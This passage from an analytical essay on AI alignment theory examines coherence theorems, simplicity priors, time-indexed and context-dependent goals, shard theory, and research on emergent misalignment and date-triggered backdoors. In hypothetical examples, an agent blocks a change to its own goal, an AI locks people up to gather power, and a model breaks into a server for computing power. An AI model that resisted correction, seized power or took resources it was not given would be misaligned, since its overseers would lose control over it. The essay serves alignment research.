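A commenter on the post objects that the theorem assumes what people wanted coherence arguments to prove, which is that the agent cares about certain outcomes. The reply is that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans, and so greatly changes distant parts of the world, has to behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts. This seems right, but it applies only to agents with distant goals and doesn't show that an advanced agent will have them.

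The diamond-then-paperclip agent doesn't fit the theorem as stated, because its goal rewards it during the run. But the reasoning also applies to goals with only a few rewards. Suppose a customer collects diamonds at the end of day 5 and paperclips at the end of day 10, and nothing else counts. The days in between carry no reward, so the agent's actions on those days can reveal inconsistent preferences about the two deliveries. Switching from diamonds to paperclips adds one more rewarded day, whereas the twitching robot's utility function rewards every step.

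The goal D + k × P can reward the agent every day, but an agent that makes buttons all week still fails to maximise it. The problem arises only if we can choose the rewards after watching the agent.

### Simple goals and simple policies

Another way to give the theory content is to require the utility function to be short. A simplicity prior over goals and beliefs makes different predictions from a simplicity prior over policies. It suggests that capable agents will tend to act in ways that a simple goal explains, even if no simple rule describes their actions. When people face an unfamiliar situation and have time to think, their goals and beliefs usually predict their actions better than their habits do. The coherence theorems don't establish that simple goals explain what capable agents do, so that claim needs a separate argument.

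The requirement works well against arbitrary behaviour. If a robot makes 1,000 arbitrary choices among four actions, each choice takes 2 bits to record, so a utility function that rewards exactly this sequence needs a table of about 2,000 bits. That is shorter than the 2,552 bits for "diamonds until T, then paperclips" in the earlier illustration, but another 1,000 choices would double the table without lengthening the diamond-and-paperclip goal.

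The table grows much faster if the robot's choices also depend on what it sees. Suppose it sees one of two signals at each step and makes an arbitrary choice for every possible series of signals so far. A table for ten steps needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries, or 4,092 bits at two bits each.

A simplicity prior makes complicated twitching robots improbable, but not simple ones. A robot that always makes the same twitch doesn't need a table, because its utility function only has to check that every action has the code for that twitch, which might take 30 bits. Defining a diamond took 500 bits in the illustration, so the prior favours "always twitch" over "diamonds, always" by a very large factor. The prior also gives fairly high weight to a robot that moves at random, if its goal can be "do whatever the random number generator outputs".

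A simplicity prior over goals still helps the diamond-maker. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe the ability to plan and the knowledge needed to make diamonds. Describing the diamond-maker's policy might then take about 1,000,520 bits, including that million, while describing its goal takes only 520 because the planning and knowledge are taken for granted. "Always twitch" takes about 30 bits either way. Switching from policies to goals therefore reduces the robot's advantage from about a million bits to about 490, mostly because the agent is assumed to be able to plan already.

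Even if we assume that an agent can plan, we still don't know what it plans for. For any policy there is a goal of the form "follow this policy", and describing that goal takes only slightly longer than describing the policy. To exclude such goals, we need a reason why an agent would not care about its own actions in this way.

Fernandez accepts that an agent can maximise expected utility without behaving in a goal-directed way. But he argues that if it is a good idea for you to model an agent as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Modelling Shah's robot as a maximiser is pointless, because we have to know what it does before we can write down its utility function.

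By this test, the diamond-then-paperclip agent is worth modelling as a maximiser. Someone who knows its goal, with k = 1, can predict what it will do in situations it hasn't faced. If its factory burns down before the morning of day 7, it will build another, but if the fire comes after that and before the morning of day 10, it will make a paperclip by hand.

### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but denies that this makes coherence useless for predicting behaviour. An argument can give us reason to expect some behaviours more than others without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what it actually wants and believes, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions.

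Grace imagines a twitching creature, Alex, that has preferences of its own. Alex's twitches maximise Shah's utility function, but suppose Alex doesn't particularly want to twitch. If it can notice this and change itself, it will, and its behaviour will change. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

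Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the one it first had for $5. If it enjoys accepting offers, nothing is wrong. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these differently each time it compares them, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

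Such pressure can also come from an agent's designers, who don't want it to waste their money, or from competition with agents that waste less. Grace guesses that an agent under this pressure will usually end up close to where it started. If it was willing to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact series of trades. It then works against itself less often and pursues its goals more forcefully. If that is right, pressure towards coherence will rarely turn an agent into a twitching robot, and will tend to make agents more goal-directed.

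It is hard to tell how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't stopped humans from making inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries. The pressure also may not apply to a system that has no preferences and only tends to behave in certain ways. Shah's robot could be such a system, so Grace's argument shows that we shouldn't expect many robots like it to come from agents that started out wanting something, but not that the robot itself would change.

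Grace also gives the example of an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She says it faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because it isn't incoherent. The same goes for an agent that wants diamonds before T and paperclips afterwards. Pressure could still come from outside. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. A factory owner who wants diamonds all year would have a similar reason to remove the switch date from the agent that runs the factory, but an owner with orders for diamonds in December and paperclips in January would not.

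### Preferences that someone has to write down

If an AI system cared only about the state of the world in the distant future, it would be likely to treat everything before then, including people's objections, as a means or an obstacle. Some alignment researchers therefore hope to build systems that also have other preferences, such as a preference for people to stay in control throughout. The coherence theorems don't rule this out. Critics accept that such preferences are possible, but say that someone still has to write them down as a utility function over histories, including how to trade them off against everything else. That function may turn out to be so complicated that a system is unlikely to learn it.

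Part of this dispute arises because people use "consequentialist" in both a narrow and a wide sense. Even the twitching robot is consequentialist in the wide sense, so predicting that advanced AI will be consequentialist is informative only in the narrow sense.

A small example shows why it matters to write the preference down. Suppose an AI system can either leave people in charge for ten days, which gives them 20 units of power each day, or lock them up for nine days, gather power itself, and hand it all over on day 10. How much it can hand over depends on its abilities.

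| Utility function | Leave people in charge | Lock them up, hand over 100 | Lock them up, hand over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's power on day 10 | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| People's power, added up over the days | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| People's power on their worst day | 20 | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose utility depends only on the final state locks people up whether the system can hand over 100 units or 300. Adding up people's power across the days prevents this at 100 units but not at 300. Counting only the worst day prevents it in both cases. But if an accident leaves people with no power on day 1, the worst day is already 0, and what happens to them afterwards no longer affects the agent's utility. We could add a clause to deal with accidents, but that clause might need exceptions of its own. This shows that "people should stay in control" isn't yet a utility function, though it doesn't prove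 that every good version is complicated.

The goal D + k × P meets the critics' demand because it specifies what counts, when it counts, and how to trade diamonds off against paperclips. But it doesn't specify whether D and P count only what the agent makes itself. Critics point out that a preference about an agent's own conduct may not carry over to its successors. An agent that objects only to committing murder itself might build a machine that has no such objection, whereas an agent that wants more people to be alive will want its successors to want that too. Similarly, if D and P count only the agent's own output, it gains no utility from diamonds made by a second robot. If they count diamonds and paperclips from any source, the agent has a reason to build helpers and give them the same switch date.

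### Useful agents

A different reply to Shah is that coherence arguments are meant to be combined with prior expectations about an agent's goals. We already know a lot about what people are likely to want, from what they tell us and from our own experience. We can also expect an advanced AI system to be useful for certain tasks and to deal with a wide range of obstacles. These expectations narrow down its possible goals, and only after that do coherence arguments lead us to conclude that expected utility is a good way to model it.

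This excludes the twitching robot immediately, because it is no use to anyone. It also excludes a long table of fixed responses, which will fail at the first obstacle that isn't in the table. It doesn't exclude the diamond-then-paperclip agent, which can be useful to a customer who wants both products, and which plans around obstacles such as fires. (Whether training would in fact produce such an agent is a separate question.)

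But an agent that cares about its own actions can still be useful and general. Suppose a trading program A maximises profit. A second program gets one point whenever it does what A would do, unless that is illegal, in which case it gets the point for making no trade. The second program can deal with nearly as many situations as A and earns nearly as much, but like Shah's robot, it values only taking certain actions, not profit.

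The writer who proposed this example calls agents that care about the state of the whole world "WorldSUM agents", and argues that AI systems can be useful without being like that. A chess program, for instance, can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves. People may also prefer to limit a system's actions because they don't fully trust its goals or its calculations. But the limits have drawbacks. Training A and then a copy might roughly double the expense, and a highly capable A could do harm before anyone has made a safer copy.

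The details of the scoring also matter, as they did for the robot with the battery. Suppose an agent gets one point on each of the ten days for doing what a maximiser of D + P would do, unless the maximiser would resist a change to its goal, in which case the agent gets the point for standing still. Someone plans to make the agent want only diamonds from day 6 on, and the agent could spend a day blocking the change.

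If the agent accepts the change, it gets 5 points for days 1 to 5 and none after that, because it will be making diamonds when the maximiser would make paperclips. If it blocks the change, it loses one point for breaking the rule but gets the other 9, so it blocks the change. If breaking the rule once also cancels all later points, blocking leaves it with at most 4 points, so it accepts the change.

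## Whether training produces goals that depend on context

Training adjusts the weights of a network that can often do many things already, and a small adjustment might be enough to add a condition such as a date to its goal. People often use the bit count to predict what training will produce. In the earlier illustration, they expect a trained network to learn the constant goal because "diamonds until T, then paperclips" takes 32 more bits to state than "diamonds plus paperclips, always". This prediction assumes that training builds a goal from scratch.

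Gillen and mattmacdermott argue about whether training produces context-dependent goals in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished written dialogue on the Alignment Forum. MacDermott distinguishes two kinds of goal-directed system. One works towards a fixed goal in every context. The other can also pursue goals capably, but which goal it pursues, if any, depends on the context. He thinks a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals but doesn't need a fixed one, and he considers fixed goals far more dangerous. Gillen expects high capability to lead to long-term goals that stay the same across contexts.

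The diamond-then-paperclip agent has a fixed goal in this sense, even though what it makes depends on the date, because in December it already values January's paperclips. An agent has a context-dependent goal if what it wants changes with the date, from diamonds in December to paperclips in January.

### A branch for "blah"

MacDermott imagines training a model to answer only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and otherwise training it to be a capable researcher. At least two programs would behave this way:

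- If the prompt contains "blah", print "blah". Otherwise, run the usual planning algorithm.
- Always run the planning algorithm, but if the prompt contains "blah", make producing "blah" the goal and search for a way to achieve it.

He expects training to produce the first program because it is simpler. Gillen replies that the same behaviour could come from an agent that finds "blah" beautiful, fears punishment for leaving it out, or has something like a compulsion. He also thinks simplicity should be measured relative to the algorithm already there, which in a neural network probably means by the size of the change to the weights. The same weights produce every word, and in all other contexts they run the planner, so training may favour using the planner here too.

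MacDermott accepts this measure for the sake of argument and thinks it still favours the branch. To give the planner a new goal, training would have to change whatever stores the old one. That change might be about as small as adding a branch if the old goal is stored in one place, but it would be much larger if the goal is spread over thousands of weights.

Gillen came to agree about "blah", because a network could handle a single word in its last layer without changing the main algorithm. MacDermott conceded that simplicity was his only argument and that training might not always produce the branch, though he was more than 80% confident that it usually would. He also suggested training a model to carry out a complicated algorithm, training it on the "blah" task as well, and then looking inside it to see whether it had modified the algorithm or bypassed it.

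Gillen and MacDermott disagree about longer outputs. Gillen's example is an eleven-character string that language models have seen a huge number of times, probably always with the same last letter. If a local pattern always determined the output, a model could never write the string with a different ending, even on request. MacDermott answers that this string never conflicts with the model's usual way of predicting text. In the "blah" examples, by contrast, everything else in the prompt might point to "dog" as the next word, so training favors a bypass.

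A fixed response that bypasses the planner would not be enough for an agent that has to make paperclips starting in January, because it couldn't deal with a fire or a shortage of wire. The agent needs its planner in both months, and the date has to change the planner's goal. The "blah" example therefore gives some reason to expect date-dependent habits, but much less to expect date-dependent goals.

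### Habits against general problem-solving

MacDermott's other examples are closer to planning. In one, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training penalises any use of the letter "g". He expects the model to learn some ways round the restriction, such as synonyms, but also to use fewer techniques with names like "graph aggregation". In another, training rewards ideas in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as judged by GPT-4. The model might then ignore some effective strategies that another model would pursue. He thinks that in both cases training changes which strategies the model considers but not its goal.

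Gillen agrees that the letter g could matter when a problem has many solutions. But if the only solution is full of g's, a model that avoids the letter will score badly in training. He is also less sure where a network would store the research style, which could be in the model's preferences, habits, memory or many small biases. If the style is a habit, the model may notice after six months of research that it never has certain kinds of ideas, and work to correct this. If the style is part of its goal, the model may keep it even after discovering that it gets in the way of other goals.

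Their main test case is a model that needs more computing power for a six-month research project and could get it by breaking into a server. MacDermott thinks a model could be very good at research and know how to break in, yet never consider doing so when it plans. He compares this to a system that plans its chess moves by looking ahead but repeats jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

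Gillen argues that research constantly requires a model to notice what it lacks and find a way to get it, so a model that has practised this in thousands of contexts should also do it when it lacks computing power. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any genuinely novel project that are further from the training data than seeking computing power would be. MacDermott had no refutation, but he doubts that such patterns apply equally everywhere. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although these are the same fact. Its planning could then use the fact in one situation but not in the other. Gillen accepts this about particular facts, but thinks the procedure for seeking missing knowledge is general.

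By the end, Gillen had agreed that training can give a model dispositions that aren't goals but affect which strategies it uses. The remaining dispute was whether these dispositions last when they get in the way. His argument seems strongest for habits that make a model fail at training tasks, because training works against those habits but doesn't correct ones that never hurt performance.

Neither position rules out a time-indexed goal. If an agent wants diamonds all year but habitually makes paperclips in January, it should eventually recognize through general problem-solving that the habit wastes wire. But if it values the paperclips it makes in January, making them isn't a waste.

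### Values that a context triggers

Some writers doubt that trained agents have fixed goals. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, a value is a contextual influence on decisions. Rewards strengthen whatever led to them, and the resulting "shard" is most active in situations similar to those where it led to rewards.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a LessWrong post by DragonGod, contrasts goals that depend on context with a system that maximises one fixed utility function over states. The post argues that humans and other animals do not maximise such a function. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people value friendship for itself. DragonGod expects learning to produce similar values in AI systems, but calls this speculation and has low confidence in it.

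The post quotes Turner, who calls utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". It helps him turn his wishes for dogs and diamonds into a sensible plan that doesn't waste resources that could get him more of either. But he says it doesn't give him "space-time-additive preferences about dogs and diamonds". An agent with such preferences would add up dogs and diamonds over all places and times and use the total in every context, much as the time-indexed agent uses D + k × P.

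Such an agent might unify its values at least partly to avoid trades that lose it diamonds. Suppose it values a dog at 20 diamonds in a jeweller's shop and at 30 in a kennel. It would sell a dog for 21 diamonds in the shop and buy it back for 29 in the kennel, losing 8 diamonds each time. If it notices this, it can value dogs at 25 diamonds in both places and refuse both trades. This removes the conflict without requiring the agent to decide how much it values dogs in the next century or on other planets.

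A commenter on the post expects that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they currently care about, but won't want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves against their existing preferences. DragonGod makes a similar point by asking whether the reader would take a pill that replaced all their values with one simple utility function. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, applied to an agent with many values.

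Another commenter points out that an agent can refuse the pill and still build a separate machine that maximises a fixed goal. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a capable machine of that kind, since capable systems come from training or evolution. The commenter answers that one can always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans against a goal, which would be inefficient at first but could improve. So even if training produces only agents with context-triggered values, agents with fixed goals could still be built later.

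Unifying such values could produce a time-indexed goal. Suppose that in December an agent wants diamonds to be made all year, and in January it wants paperclips to be made all year. Without a compromise, the agent would use up wire in December that it would need for paperclips in January, and in January it would melt down any diamond-making machinery for parts. A reasonable compromise would be to make diamonds in December and paperclips in January. If the agent adopted this compromise in every context, it would have a single goal with a set date for switching from diamonds to paperclips.

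Gillen calls reflection probably the biggest obstacle to keeping context-dependent dispositions, but his dialogue with MacDermott stopped before they discussed it properly. He guesses that MacDermott would propose training a model not to reflect, even where it would obviously help, and accepting a small loss of capability. One reader hopes that developers could block only high-level reflection. The reply is that solving hard problems regularly requires rethinking the whole strategy, so it may not be possible to block high-level reflection and still have a useful system.

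### Experiments on simplicity bias

Experiments can partly answer whether neural networks tend toward simple solutions at all. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) reports experiments on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The experimenters gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

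Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The experimenters weakened this bias by drawing the random weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias did much better than networks with the weak bias when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. Networks with the strong bias usually learned a function simpler than the target.

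The strength of the bias matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. With the weak bias, the network mostly produced complex functions, even though the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. With the strong bias, the lower probability of each complex function roughly cancelled out their greater number, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. The same cancellation happened when we added up all the possible switch dates.

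This measure of complexity applies to lists of 128 answers, so it doesn't tell us whether a network would find "diamonds, always" simple.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested when a network gives up a simple solution for a more complex one. Their theory adds two costs:

total cost = bits to describe the solution + number of examples × bits lost per example

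A complex solution takes longer to describe but has a lower loss on each example, so it is favoured once there are enough examples. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a watermark at the edge of the image. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The watermarks were very informative, but a network had to memorise each pattern, and different parts of the data used different sets of watermarks.

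As the number of examples grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one version of the task and from shape to watermarks in another. More watermark patterns delayed the second switch, as the theory predicts. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory describes a sudden jump.

A date resembles the watermark, since it shows which part of the data an example comes from. We can apply the formula to a learner that can already make both products and has to learn which one to make. Suppose the date and the branch take 32 bits, as before, and nothing else reveals which product is right:

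| Share of examples from January | Bits lost per example without the date | Examples needed before the date pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 32 |
| One in 1,000 | About 0.0114 | About 2,800 |
| None | 0 | Never |

In the middle row, only about three of the 2,800 examples come from January. A bias toward simplicity therefore only weakly discourages a network from learning a switch that appears in the training data, though it strongly discourages learning one that doesn't. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the earlier training on broad data, makes complex solutions even easier to learn, because the network has already learned much of the structure they need. That agrees with Gillen's point that simplicity depends on what the network already contains. But the networks Marty and colleagues trained started from random weights, and they learned to classify images rather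 than to pursue goals.

Standard training methods keep a network's weights small, and a theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects the size of the weights with simplicity. The theorem applies to networks that run the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. For large K, the smallest total weight that can compute a function of Kolmogorov complexity K is approximately K/log₂K, in suitable units.

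The approximation is too coarse to support the bit count for a switch date. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, and 32 more bits raise it by only about 1.5. The theorem guarantees that the ratio between the two sides approaches 1 as K grows, so an error of 1%, or 500 units, could hide that increase. The result also concerns the best possible network, which training may not find, and Musat thinks typical random weights are unlikely to follow the same rule.

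### Whether narrow training stays narrow

MacDermott's branch would leave the rest of a model unchanged, but researchers have found that training on a narrow task can have much wider effects. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples also behaves badly when asked unrelated questions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad, but the model behaves worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. They also found moderate to high overlap between how the training shifted this activity on the training prompts and on the test questions. This looks more like a change to shared mechanisms than an isolated branch, and the dependence on the earlier model fits Gillen's view.

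However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that such results can easily mislead. Narrow training made models misbehave, and a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost immediately. Much of this quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the experimenters equalised the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could switch models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. If answer length can affect the outcome this much, a change in a model's behaviour is weak evidence of a change in its goals.

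### A policy or a goal

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes language models trained to act differently depending on the year given in the prompt. This shows that a model can have a date-dependent policy, but not that it has a date-dependent goal.

An experimenter could test whether there is a goal behind the policy by giving the model a choice in December that affects January. The table compares a plain rule ("make diamonds in December and paperclips in January") with two planning agents, with k = 1.

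| Choice in December | Plain rule | Goal that will be replaced | Time-indexed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a new method that makes more diamonds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give up one diamond to make three more paperclips in January | No | No | Yes |
| Give up one diamond to go on making diamonds in January | No | Yes | No |

Making fewer diamonds in order to prepare for January is the clearest sign of a time-indexed goal. Refusing to prepare is weaker evidence against one, because an agent with a low k would also refuse. The experimenter should therefore vary the number of extra paperclips and see whether the model accepts when the number is high enough.

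The model might also have learned to prepare by copying examples. Gillen defines robust planning as planning that still works when completely new obstacles appear. He says that to recognise it, an observer has to know enough about an agent's history to be sure it isn't repeating earlier actions, and has to watch it overcome many different obstacles. With the paperclip agent, an observer could block the usual way of preparing and see whether the agent finds another.

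The hedonistic agent would also prepare, but unlike the agent with a time-indexed goal, it would accept an offer to make its January goal trivially easy to satisfy.

Changing the year between separate conversations does not test any of this, because nothing the model does in one conversation affects the other. The test needs a single task that starts before the date and continues after it.
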